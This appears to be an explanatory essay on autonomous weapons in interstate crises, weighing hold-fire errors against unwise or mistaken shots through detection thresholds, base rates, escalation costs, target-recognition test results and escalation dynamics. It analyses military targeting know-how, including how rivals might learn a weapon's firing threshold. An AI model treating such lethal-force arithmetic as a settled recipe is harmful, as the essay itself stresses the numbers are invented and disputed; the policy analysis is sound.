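# Autonomous weapons that hold fire and autonomous weapons that fire unwisely: two targeting errors and crisis stability

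## What are the two errors, and when is firing or holding fire a mistake?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Most navies already own a simple kind, the close-in gun that shoots down missiles just before they reach a ship, and militaries are developing more capable ones. Such weapons can make two opposite errors. A hold-fire error occurs when the weapon does not fire, although force would be lawful, and holding back does harm. A firing error occurs when it fires although restraint would have been wiser. Either error can lead to deaths in a war, and might also help decide whether war begins between states that are close to it.

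Suppose two states claim the same uninhabited islands. After weeks of threats, one sends an armed autonomous aircraft to patrol around the islands alongside a piloted fighter. The other state sends a drone, which approaches the two aircraft, turns away, then returns and comes closer. It may be taking photographs or preparing to attack. The autonomous aircraft's software has a few seconds to fire or hold fire, and no human will review the choice before it takes effect.

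*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a similar scenario. A Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 and its four autonomous escorts over contested islands in the South China Sea, and one escort rams the drone because the F-35 is too close for it to shoot. Leys offered the scenario as an educated guess, but parts of it have happened. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent an F-15 to intercept it, and the drone eventually left (Scharre, *Army of None*, 2018). Japan then announced that it would shoot down any drone that entered its territory, and China replied that it would treat an attack on its drones as an "act of war". A human pilot flew the F-15, so the incident leaves open what happens when software makes the same decision.

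### Autonomous weapons, crises and escalation

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows one that the US Department of Defense adopted in a 2012 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised at the time. The weapon must itself both select and engage its targets, so a missile that flies to a target picked by a person is not autonomous in this sense. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article on the law of armed conflict, found versions of the same definition at the International Committee of the Red Cross, at Human Rights Watch and among critics of the weapons. This agreement is informal, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still have no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) objected that people routinely conflate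 the narrower terms. The American wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The definition covers weapons that pose very different risks in a confrontation. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy, compared several that hunt enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar, and Scharre classed it as semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive on whatever radar it finds, so its operator need only know roughly where radars might be. A Harpy cannot return to base, so launching one amounts to a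 decision to use lethal force. But a military can send an aircraft that can return, such as the one over the islands, on patrol before anybody has decided to fight. Scharre concluded that if such an aircraft is fully autonomous, its owner may have handed it the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of target.

It is flying in a crisis, which means a period of high tension and military activity between states before either has launched an armed attack. This definition is close to the one Leys used in a legal study of the same problem, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020). Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or believes that it must. If one government becomes convinced that whoever shoots first will destroy the other's patrol, the crisis is unstable, even if that government is mistaken.

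Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can come about in three ways:

- Deliberate escalation is chosen. A government orders the drone shot down in order to show resolve.
- Accidental escalation is something that nobody chose. A software fault releases a missile.
- Inadvertent escalation is the unforeseen result of a chosen act. A government orders the drone shot down in the belief that its rival will shrug, and the rival mobilises.

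Autonomous weapons fit these categories awkwardly. Over the islands, a commander chose the patrol and engineers chose the rules for firing, but no one chose to fire at this particular drone. If the aircraft malfunctions, the result is an accident, but if it follows its instructions and a war results, that looks more like inadvertent escalation, because people chose the instructions and didn't foresee the consequences.

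### Four outcomes, and what they leave out

The simplest way to score the encounter is to ask whether the drone was really attacking and whether the weapon fired.

| | Weapon fires | Weapon holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone is attacking** | Attack stopped | Attack missed |
| **Drone is not attacking** | Needless shot | Drone passes unharmed |

This grading would be complete for a smoke alarm, because nobody wants a real fire to go unreported. A weapon in a crisis is harder to grade when the attack is real, which is the case in the top row. A government may regret a shot that stopped a real attack, or be relieved that its aircraft took a hit and did not fire. The table records only whether the weapon classified the drone correctly, not whether the law allowed the shot or whether the shot served the government's purposes.

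An attack can be lawful and still be unwise. CNAS (2018), the website of Scharre's research centre, retells an example from his time as a soldier. His squad came across a young girl who was scouting for the enemy. The laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her because she was taking part in hostilities. They were sure that shooting her would be wrong, and they moved to a safer area. A machine instructed to kill enemy combatants whenever the law allowed would have attacked her.

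The soldiers' objection was moral, but over the islands the objection to a lawful shot would more likely be political. Scharre described this problem in 2016. He thought it plausible that militaries would send armed autonomous aircraft to patrol a conflict area when tensions were high, because no pilot would be at risk and because the aircraft could react quickly and defend itself if an enemy jammed its communications. The danger was that it might engage "an otherwise legitimate enemy target" when its operator did not intend any engagement. This could happen even if its sensors and software worked correctly. It could cause unintended escalation, and the consequences could be severe in a crisis.

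A warship is a legitimate target in a war, but before a war it usually is not, unless it is attacking or about to. Scharre's example, read strictly, might therefore describe an unlawful shot. His report sets legal questions aside and assumes that militaries can use autonomous weapons lawfully in at least some situations. He gives a stricter case in *Army of None*, where he wrote that even a robot that shoots only in self-defence could fire when humans wished it had not, and that if it killed another country's soldiers or civilians, calming things down might be difficult.

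Firing errors therefore fall into two kinds. In a misidentification shot, the target is not what the weapon took it for. For example, the aircraft over the islands destroys a camera drone because it wrongly classifies the drone as starting an attack run. In a lawful but unwise shot, the weapon identifies the target correctly and may lawfully attack it, but the shot damages the political aim. Suppose the drone does open fire on the autonomous aircraft, and the law lets a state defend an uncrewed aircraft as it would a crewed one. The aircraft fires back and destroys the drone, although the aircraft's owner was a day away from a settlement and would gladly have lost the aircraft to secure it.

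Official policy already allows for this second kind of mistake. The Pentagon most wants to prevent an "unintended engagement", meaning force that damages people or objects its operators did not intend to target. As Scharre quotes it, the definition includes unacceptable collateral damage, judged by the law of war, the rules of engagement (a military's own orders about when its forces may fire) and the commander's intent, so a lawful shot can still go against what the commander intended.

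Whether a shot was unwise is a separate question from whether it was intended, because a commander can intend a foolish shot and an unintended one can turn out to do no damage. Intent is also much easier to establish. To call a shot unwise is to claim that things would have gone better without it, and after a war has begun almost any early shot will look unwise. The law of war has a sensible rule for a similar problem. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, a court should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. By the same standard, a shot is unwise if a well-informed leader, knowing what was knowable that day, would have wanted the weapon to hold fire.

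Such a leader may know things that are not in the sensor data. Israel has shot down drones that entered its airspace, Syria shot down an American one in 2015, and Turkey shot down a presumed Russian one a few months later. None of these incidents led to a larger fight. *Army of None* suggests that this is perhaps partly because nobody disputed whose airspace it was, whereas a state that lost a drone over contested islands might feel compelled to escalate to back up its claim. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The book's list of clear cases also includes an alleged Indian drone that Pakistan shot down over the part of Kashmir it controls, which India also claims. So at least one shootdown over disputed territory did not lead to a wider conflict. The point about sensors still holds, because a small drone looks much the same on radar over Israel as over the Senkakus.

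### Why holding fire is an error only when it does harm

The two errors are defined asymmetrically because where international law permits force, it usually does not require it. Self-defence is a right, and a state that declines to use it breaks no rule. So the fact that a weapon held fire when it could lawfully have fired is not, alone, evidence of a mistake. Holding fire must also be shown to have done harm.

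In the encounter over the islands, holding fire may or may not be an error. If the drone shoots down the piloted fighter while the autonomous aircraft flies alongside and does nothing, the autonomous aircraft has clearly made the hold-fire error. If the drone rams the autonomous aircraft, the harm is one lost machine, and a government might accept that loss to keep the peace. If the drone locks on to the fighter as though to fire and then goes home, holding fire was not an error, even if the law would have allowed a shot when the danger was greatest.

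Firing can be an error even if it was lawful and killed no one, as long as restraint would have been wiser. The definitions therefore demand more evidence from someone who claims that holding fire was a mistake, but such a claim can be proved. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun. Its designers let the crew set it to engage incoming missiles automatically, because holding fire until a sailor approved could be fatal to the ship.

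Writers on the subject nevertheless say little about the missed shot. Scharre begins with a general definition of failure, under which an autonomous system fails whenever it stops behaving as its operator intends. That definition would cover a weapon that holds fire when its operator wants it to shoot. But he then describes the risk of autonomous weapons as that of engaging targets other than the ones the operator intended, which leaves this case out. The Pentagon's 2012 guidelines aimed to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced them, again sets out to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. This emphasis is reasonable, because a runaway weapon can keep shooting until it runs out of ammunition, but as a result the missed shot, unlike the wrongful one, has no official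 name or literature.

### Why less force is lawful in a crisis than in a war

In a war between states, the legal problem for a weapon is often recognising whether an object is a tank, a fighter jet or an ammunition depot. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law in most cases permits an attack on such objects, provided that the attacker minimises the risk to civilians and that the expected harm to them is not excessive. The article calls recognition "a rather straightforward exercise" between regular armed forces, but accepts that it becomes much harder in wars against fighters who do not wear uniforms.

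In a crisis, identifying an object does little to establish whether a weapon may lawfully fire on it. Force is always illegal, as Leys notes, unless it is used in self-defence or authorised by the UN Security Council. Neither side has yet launched an armed attack, so a fighter jet that would be a lawful target on the first day of a war is usually an unlawful one the day before. The weapon has to recognise an attack, which depends on behaviour and intention as well as shape and speed. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever use anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not yet landed. Even lawyers who would allow it require the attack to be very close.

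In a crisis, a hold-fire error can occur only when an attack is under way or about to begin, because only then would force be lawful. A firing error can occur during the rest of the patrol. This difference in opportunity does not determine which error is more harmful, since a few missed attacks could do more damage than many needless shots, or less.

In a crisis, misidentification also includes wrongly classifying what a target is doing. The aircraft over the islands might identify the drone's make and model correctly but classify its approach as an attack by mistake. Firing would then be a misidentification shot too, because the drone was not attacking. However, an autonomous aircraft carrying out an order like Japan's of 2013 might correctly classify a drone as a harmless intruder and shoot it down anyway. Whether that shot was lawful would depend partly on whose airspace it was, which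 the two states dispute. If it was unlawful, it would be a firing error of neither kind, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the order.

Writers on autonomous weapons often borrow statisticians' terms for detection errors. A false positive, or Type I error, is an alarm when nothing is there. Leys uses "false positives" for an American early-warning system of the 1950s that reported a flock of geese as a Soviet missile launch. Of the mistakes listed, only the misidentification shot is a false positive. A lawful but unwise shot is a true positive, because there was an attack and the weapon detected it. Better sensors should reduce misidentification shots. So should a higher firing threshold (how sure the system must be that a target is hostile before it fires), though it would also cause more missed attacks. Neither will stop a weapon from accurately hitting a target that its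 government did not want attacked.

"False negative", or Type II error, is an equally imprecise name for the hold-fire error. A weapon may fail to detect an attack that does no harm. That is a false negative but not an error in the sense used for weapons. A weapon may also detect an attack and hold fire because its rules forbid a shot. If the pilot beside it dies, that is a hold-fire error without a false negative. "Hold-fire error", "misidentification shot" and "lawful but unwise shot" are shorthand, not terms of law or military doctrine, and a lawyer or an air-defence officer would want to know much more about the drone before accepting any of them.

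## Why does reducing one error usually increase the other?

The sensors on the aircraft over the islands cannot detect an attack directly, so the software combines radar returns, camera images and a record of the drone's movements into a score for how closely the drone resembles an attacker. Attackers tend to score higher than harmless contacts, but the scores overlap. A camera drone that dives for a better picture may score higher than an armed drone that approaches slowly. Engineers or commanders must choose the score at which the weapon fires, and wherever they set it, some harmless contacts will score above it or some attackers will score below it.

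Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for such choices, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applied it to an autonomous weapon. The theory separates the quality of the sensor from where the threshold is set. Quality, or sensitivity, is the distance between the two groups of scores. The threshold can be set anywhere on the scale, whatever the sensor's quality. Lowering it catches more real signals but also causes more false alarms (*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, 2020), and raising it does the reverse.

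Some invented numbers illustrate how much one error rises as the other falls. Suppose that the scores for attacks and for harmless contacts follow bell curves of equal width, and that a system's present setting detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts. The table lists other pairs of errors that the system could produce at different settings, alongside those of a better sensor whose two curves are about a quarter further apart.

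| Harmless contacts wrongly flagged | Attacks missed, original sensor | Attacks missed, better sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 10% |

Changing the threshold without changing the sensor reduces one error by increasing the other. To cut wrongful flags from 1% to 0.01%, the original system must miss 40% of attacks instead of 5%. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but whether it does depends on the threshold. A navy that buys the better sensor and also chooses the strictest setting will miss 10% of attacks, twice the original 5%.

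Engineers plot the two error rates at each threshold as a curve, the receiver operating characteristic, and compare sensors by their curves. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) analyzes ground sensors that guard an area against intruders. Each false alarm sends a drone on a useless search. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then more intruders get through. Reducing both errors requires a more expensive sensor. The drone detector in *UAV-DETR* (2026) sometimes mistook birds for drones and also lost small drones against the textured walls of city buildings. A higher threshold might have removed some of the false detections of birds, but it would not have recovered the missed drones.

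### When is the evidence good enough to fire?

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the contact is attacking, F the cost of firing at a harmless contact, and M the cost of missing a real attack. Assume for now that correct choices cost nothing. If the weapon fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice when

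pM > (1 − p)F, or, rearranged, p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a wrongful shot does 90 units of harm and a missed attack does 10, the weapon should fire only when p, the probability of an attack, exceeds 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9. At p = 0.8, an attack is four times as likely as not, but the weapon should still hold fire because the expected harm is 18 from firing and 8 from holding. At p = 0.95, the figures are 4.5 and 9.5, so it should fire. Swapping the two harms lowers the threshold to 0.1. The crew of a ship relying on a Phalanx gun is in roughly that position, since a wrongful shot would often do far less harm than losing the ship.

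M is an average over all missed attacks, including those that do little damage, so the same evidence may justify firing to protect the piloted fighter but not to protect the autonomous aircraft.

### The same weapon in a crisis and in a war

The probability p depends on both the score and the base rate, which is the share of all detected contacts that are attacks. Suppose the system that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts fires at everything it flags, and that 1 contact in 1,000 during a crisis is an attack. For every 1,000 contacts detected, the system will fire, on average, at 0.95 attacks and 9.99 harmless contacts. Only about 9% of the contacts it fires at (0.95 of 10.94) are attacks, even though it classifies about 99% of all contacts correctly.

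Such a weapon could still be worth switching on if missed attacks were harmful enough. If F is the harm from a wrongful shot and M is the harm from a missed attack, the total harm per 1,000 contacts is 9.99F + 0.05M if the weapon fires automatically and M if it always holds fire. Automatic fire is therefore better only if 0.95M exceeds 9.99F, meaning that a missed attack is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a wrongful shot.

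Suppose that in a war, 500 of 1,000 contacts are attacks. The same system, with its sensor and software unchanged, now flags 475 attacks and 5 harmless contacts, so about 99% of its alarms are real. Automatic fire results in 5 wrongful shots and 25 missed attacks, while always holding fire results in 500 missed attacks. Automatic fire is therefore the better policy unless a wrongful shot is more than 95 times as harmful as a missed attack.

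A commander could adjust the threshold to suit the base rate, which is less crude than always firing at alarms or never firing. With F = 90 and M = 10, firing in the wartime example is justified only if an attacker would be at least 9 times as likely as a harmless contact to produce the sensor readings. In the crisis, an attacker would need to be about 9,000 times as likely to produce them. If the scores follow bell curves, the best wartime setting would miss about 8% of attacks and the best crisis setting about 62%. So with these values of F and M, a weapon set correctly for a crisis would let most attacks through, and each miss that did harm would still be a hold-fire error.

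In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detectors in computer security need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because intrusions are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low that rate must be. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same problem in the surveillance of people, and adds that stricter matching has diminishing returns. Requiring more matching attributes before flagging someone removes false alarms, but past a certain point it also misses real targets, so the reliability of a flag improves more slowly.

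The Patriot, an American air-defence system, had this problem in Iraq in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The crews missed none of the missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, but Patriots also wrongly fired at two coalition aircraft. That is about 0.005% of sorties, far below the 1% in the example, but it is 18% of all Patriot engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory described as unacceptable. The board judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. In the terms used here, the Patriot was using a wartime setting at a base rate closer to that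 of a crisis.

Published test results can hide the effect. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports both the share of drones that a detector misses and the share of its detections that are false. Only the second figure depends on how many drones there are. For the system in the example, it would be about 1% in the war and 91% in the crisis. *EchoHawk* (2026), which detects drones by sound, avoids this problem by reporting how many drones it catches at fixed false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It includes those figures because operators of counter-drone systems tolerate few false alarms. Yet even at the 1% rate, most alarms in the crisis above would be false.

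### Why better recognition does not cure the lawful but unwise shot

So far, shooting a real attacker has cost nothing. In a crisis it may cost a good deal, because any shot can provoke retaliation or wreck a negotiation. Call this escalation cost E, and let F now stand for the additional harm of having hit something harmless. The weapon pays E whenever it fires, so it should fire only if

pM > (1 − p)F + E, or, rearranged, p > (F + E)/(F + M).

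With F = 90 and M = 10 as before, an escalation cost E of 5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, and an E of 10 raises it to 1. If E is greater than M, the threshold is above 1, so the weapon should hold fire even when the contact is certain to be attacking.

The case for automatic fire in the crisis example also weakens. The system fires 10.94 times per 1,000 contacts and incurs E each time, so automatic fire is now justified only if the harm from a missed attack exceeds about 10.5F + 11.5E.

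Perfect recognition would remove F from the problem, because the weapon would never fire at a harmless contact. The decision would then depend on whether E exceeds M, and sensors measure neither. Even with a perfect sensor, a weapon whose rule is to fire at every attacker it may lawfully shoot will still fire when E exceeds M, which is lawful but unwise. Better sensors might even make such shots more common, because a commander who trusts them may be more willing to allow automatic fire.

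However, a missed attack can also escalate a crisis. If the fighter's pilot dies, her government may find it harder to back down than if the autonomous aircraft had shot first, and M should include that risk. So E will not always exceed M, and it probably won't for an attack on a crewed warship. The argument for holding fire is strongest when the weapon is defending only itself.

E can also change overnight, even if nothing happens near the islands. It rises when diplomats come close to a settlement and falls once a war has started. An aircraft that took off with the right threshold may have the wrong one by the time it meets the drone, unless someone can still change its settings.

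### Many encounters, and one flaw in many weapons

A small risk in each encounter can become a large one over a whole patrol. If the chance of a wrongful shot is 0.1% per encounter and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shot in 500 encounters is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Ten aircraft that each meet five contacts a day would have 500 encounters in ten days. This is why Scharre warns that failures in complex systems may be unlikely at any given moment but are inevitable over a long enough time. The Defense Science Board reasoned the same way about Iraq, where 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. It argued that, at that volume, even very unlikely failures could cause friendly fire.

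Independence is a strong assumption for machines that run the same software. Scharre pointed out that if every weapon of a type has the same flaw, large numbers of them could fail at once. For example, two fleets might each have 500 aircraft, with each aircraft meeting one contact a day. In the first fleet, errors are independent and each aircraft has a 0.1% chance of firing wrongly. In the second, all the aircraft share a flaw that makes them all fire wrongly under some unusual condition, such as a new type of radar signal, which occurs on one day in a thousand. Both fleets average half a wrongful shot per day. The first has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful shot on a given day, usually one or two. The second has a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 500.

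The second fleet would look far safer in testing because the condition would probably never arise in a trial lasting a few months. Shared flaws can also cause missed attacks. If the software does not recognise one kind of attack, every aircraft in the fleet will miss it, and an opponent who discovers this can use that kind of attack everywhere.

Evidence from drone detectors that work by sound suggests that errors do cluster. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar background sounds. For the model examined in detail, false alarms were concentrated in a few categories of sound, apparently steady mechanical noises like those drones make. A detector of this kind next to a noisy generator might raise false alarms all night, even if its average rate is one in a hundred.

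Clustering also limits the benefit of adding a second sensor. Suppose the weapon fires only if two sensors agree, each with the 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate used above. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless contacts, and in the crisis example about 90% of joint alarms will be real instead of 9%. However, the pair will miss nearly 10% of attacks. If both sensors feed the same flawed software, they will make the same mistakes and most of the gain disappears.

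### How well do machines recognise targets in unfamiliar conditions?

The 95% and 1% figures are invented, and real rates depend heavily on where engineers measure them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that AI targeting systems are brittle, meaning that their performance can drop quickly in conditions unlike their training data. Even a system whose training data included the tropics may do badly there if engineers tested and adjusted it only in temperate Europe.

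*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) tested ten neural networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. When the test images came from the same scenes as the training images, the best network identified 96.4% of vehicles correctly. In a second test, the networks trained only on vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil, then had to recognise vehicles in a city, a factory and a wood. The same network's accuracy fell to 19.5%, and no network did better than 33.6%.

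Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, investigated why accuracy drops in new scenes by blanking out the vehicles and leaving only their surroundings. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in new ones. It had partly learned to recognise the places where the researchers had parked each vehicle. Showing only the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background explains some of the drop but not most of it. The network can take the same shortcut with military vehicles. On a long-established set of radar images of ten military types, it scored 99.1% on whole images and 73.3% with the vehicle removed, when guessing would have given 10%. Accuracy also depended on viewing angle, averaging 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away and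 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

Tests on ordinary camera images of military vehicles are rarer and smaller. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model, with no special training for the task, on 289 images of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81% and 88% of the vehicles correctly in two of the videos but only 45% in the third. They attribute the difference to video quality. They also note that nobody can test such a model on every possible input, so engineers have to judge it from a finite sample.

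Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran publicly available detectors on new footage of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The best detector scored about 29 out of 100. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure. These scores understate how good the technology is, because none of the detectors had trained on military footage and some lost points for drawing a box around a tank that left out its barrel. But the test counted tanks and cars as a single class, so even a perfect score would not have meant that a detector could tell them apart.

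Performance sometimes drops only modestly in unfamiliar conditions. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, every detector did worse in such conditions, but the most robust fell only from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The acoustic drone detectors also did fairly well. With thresholds meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, they had rates between 1.9% and 2.5% on the harder set of unfamiliar sounds. Even this modest increase would matter in a crisis, because only 4% or 5% of alarms in the crisis example would be real, instead of 9%. The acoustic models that were best at detecting drones in unfamiliar recordings also tended to raise more false alarms.

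An accuracy figure alone is not enough to predict which of the two errors will increase. A network that must always give an answer will mislabel objects it has not learned to recognise. When Shaya gave the network training images from the right angle for most types of vehicle but not for a few, it recognised those few only 9.0% of the time and mostly mistook them for types it had learned better. A weapon that made the same kind of mistake could take a harmless aircraft for a hostile one, or the reverse. Other software can decline to answer. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), a classifier for civilian traffic declined to label 2.4% of minivans in familiar conditions and 25.0% in unfamiliar ones. If a weapon holds fire whenever its software declines to answer, unfamiliar conditions will lead it to miss attacks rather than to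 fire wrongly.

Most comparable figures for weapons in service are not public. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified, and the French and Norwegian footage is available only to members of the European consortium that recorded it. Manufacturers' demonstrations are a poor substitute. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 demonstration in which an executive praised an algorithm for telling military vehicles from civilian ones while his video marked a pedestrian and a tree as identical targets. The public tests also measure only whether software can identify an object, and there appear to be no public error rates for recognising an attack.

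### What the arithmetic takes for granted

People will dispute the numbers used in the firing rule. An admiral responsible for a ship's crew and a diplomat responsible for a negotiation could agree about everything the sensors recorded and still choose different values for F, M and E. Running the calculation requires them to state where they differ, but it cannot settle their disagreement. Engineers face a similar problem. Liezenga and colleagues call it an open question what level of performance is reasonable for military use.

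The base rate is also hard to know because attacks in a crisis are so rare. Suppose a patrol has met 500 contacts and none attacked. With 95% confidence, this rules out only base rates above about 0.6%, six times the figure in the crisis example. If the true rate were 0.6%, about 36% of alarms would be real. Automatic fire would then beat always holding once a missed attack was 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful shot, rather than 10.5 times, so a commander with this record could defend either policy.

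The rule also relies on the software's estimate of p being sound. If the estimate is 0.95 when the true probability is 0.5, the weapon will fire, with an expected loss of 45 against 5 for holding (again with F = 90 and M = 10, and ignoring E). Such overconfidence is most likely in unfamiliar surroundings, which are likely in a crisis. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that such weaknesses can quickly become malfunctions that could lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

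Finally, opponents adapt to the weapon, which the arithmetic does not account for. They may deceive its sensors or learn how close they can fly before it fires. If a commander raises the firing threshold after a false alarm, the rival's pilots may discover that they can come closer, and the error rates from last month's patrols will no longer apply.

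## How could a weapon that fires when restraint is wiser escalate a crisis?

Suppose the autonomous aircraft over the islands shoots down the approaching drone, and its owner wishes it had held fire. The firing rule represented the political harm of such a shot as a single number, the escalation cost E. The actual size of E depends mostly on people who played no part in the shot. The other state has to notice its loss and decide what the rival government meant by the shot. Its leaders, who may come under pressure at home, then have to choose a response.

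Escalation stops if any of these four steps fails to occur. If each step occurs 60% of the time, independently of the others, a shot leads to military retaliation about 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power). Halving the probability of any one step would halve that figure. In practice the steps are not independent, because a government that believes the shot was deliberate will probably also face an angrier public. If each step still occurred 60% of the time overall, this connection would make retaliation more likely than 13%.

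### What the other side sees and infers

The drone's operators would see a video feed go dead and a radar track end. They might blame the weather or an engine fault if the drone was far out at sea, and nothing more would happen. But they would probably suspect the two aircraft nearby if it was over islands that both states watch closely.

They could not tell whether a person had decided to fire. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one, because the difference lies in the software. The drone could therefore have been lost because of an order from the rival's capital, firing rules that engineers wrote months earlier, or a fault. A government that already expects an attack is likely to assume the worst. It may reconsider if no missiles follow, no ships move and the rival's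 defence minister calls within the hour.

Even the aircraft's owner may not know why it fired. Leys observes that investigators can ask a soldier what she saw, what her orders were and whether her gun went off by accident. They cannot get an equally full and comprehensible account from a sophisticated AI system.

This uncertainty can help leaders who want to avoid a fight. In one scenario Leys published in 2018, a Russian air-defence battery near the border between Syria and Turkey shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with several prominent politicians aboard. Russia claims not to know why the battery fired and says it suspects the autonomous targeting system, but nobody outside Russia can check this. Turkey demands military action from the United States, its NATO ally, and the American public sympathises, but the American government does not want to attack Russian forces.

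The claim of a malfunction gives American leaders a way to stop escalating without appearing to give in. They can argue that an accident neither requires nor justifies a military response, and call instead for international inspections of the system or for Russia to withdraw its batteries from the area. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. He adds that it may not matter whether the claim is true.

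That holds for a government that has already decided to avoid a fight, because it needs only an explanation that its public and allies will tolerate. The United States is in that position in the scenario, but Turkey, which lost the jet, has much less reason to be satisfied. Leys accepts that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible even for an accident and retaliate to protect their credibility.

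If the injured government is undecided, it matters a great deal whether it believes the claim that the weapon malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident. One reason is that a government that ordered the shot also has a motive to blame the software. Suppose the injured government initially thinks an accident and a deliberate shot are equally likely, and expects its rival to claim a malfunction after every accident and after 80% of deliberate shots. Hearing the claim should raise the probability it assigns to an accident only from 50% to 56%.

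Actions that would hurt a liar are more persuasive. If a rival would open the aircraft's records to inspectors after 70% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate shots, an offer to do so should raise the estimated probability of an accident from 50% to about 88%. Altmann and Sauer describe a device that could supply such records by storing all the sensor and control data passing between a weapon and its human supervisors. A government could then give the data in encrypted form to an international body. They want the device for checking compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, but the same data might support an honest claim of accident. A military may still refuse to release anything that would help an opponent defeat its weapons.

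Sometimes there will be no records to release. A Harpy destroys itself when it dives on a radar. Leys points out that the strike therefore destroys the evidence that might have justified it, unless another unit has recorded the same data.

The malfunction excuse fits a misidentification, where the weapon did make a mistake, better than a lawful but unwise shot, where it worked as designed. After an unwise shot, the owner would have to lie about a malfunction or admit that people had given the weapon bad instructions. The excuse will also probably become less effective with repetition. After a second "malfunction" in a month, even a rival that believes the claim may reasonably ask why the aircraft are still flying.

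Horowitz suggests preparing for such moments with an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced misunderstandings between the two navies by having them notify each other and share information. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, and would have some incentive to notify a rival when one went wrong. He expects this to work best in peacetime, and some doubt would always remain about how autonomous a given weapon was.

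### Does a wrecked machine create less pressure for revenge?

In Leys's South China Sea scenario, an autonomous American aircraft rams a Chinese drone. He thinks this collision would probably be less likely to escalate than one that killed a pilot, since destroyed machines "do not have grieving families". He compares two events from 2016. In January, Iran detained ten American sailors in the Persian Gulf, which caused a public outcry in the United States. In December, China seized an American underwater drone, and the public reaction was muted.

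The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on two incidents involving different rivals, and nobody fired a shot in either. Researchers have since tested the idea with experiments on the loss of drones. The argument also applies only when the weapon destroyed has no crew. Removing people from weapons reduces the pressure for revenge when those weapons are lost, but not when they kill someone. If an autonomous aircraft shoots down a fighter and kills its pilot, that death creates pressure for revenge even though the attacking aircraft had no pilot.

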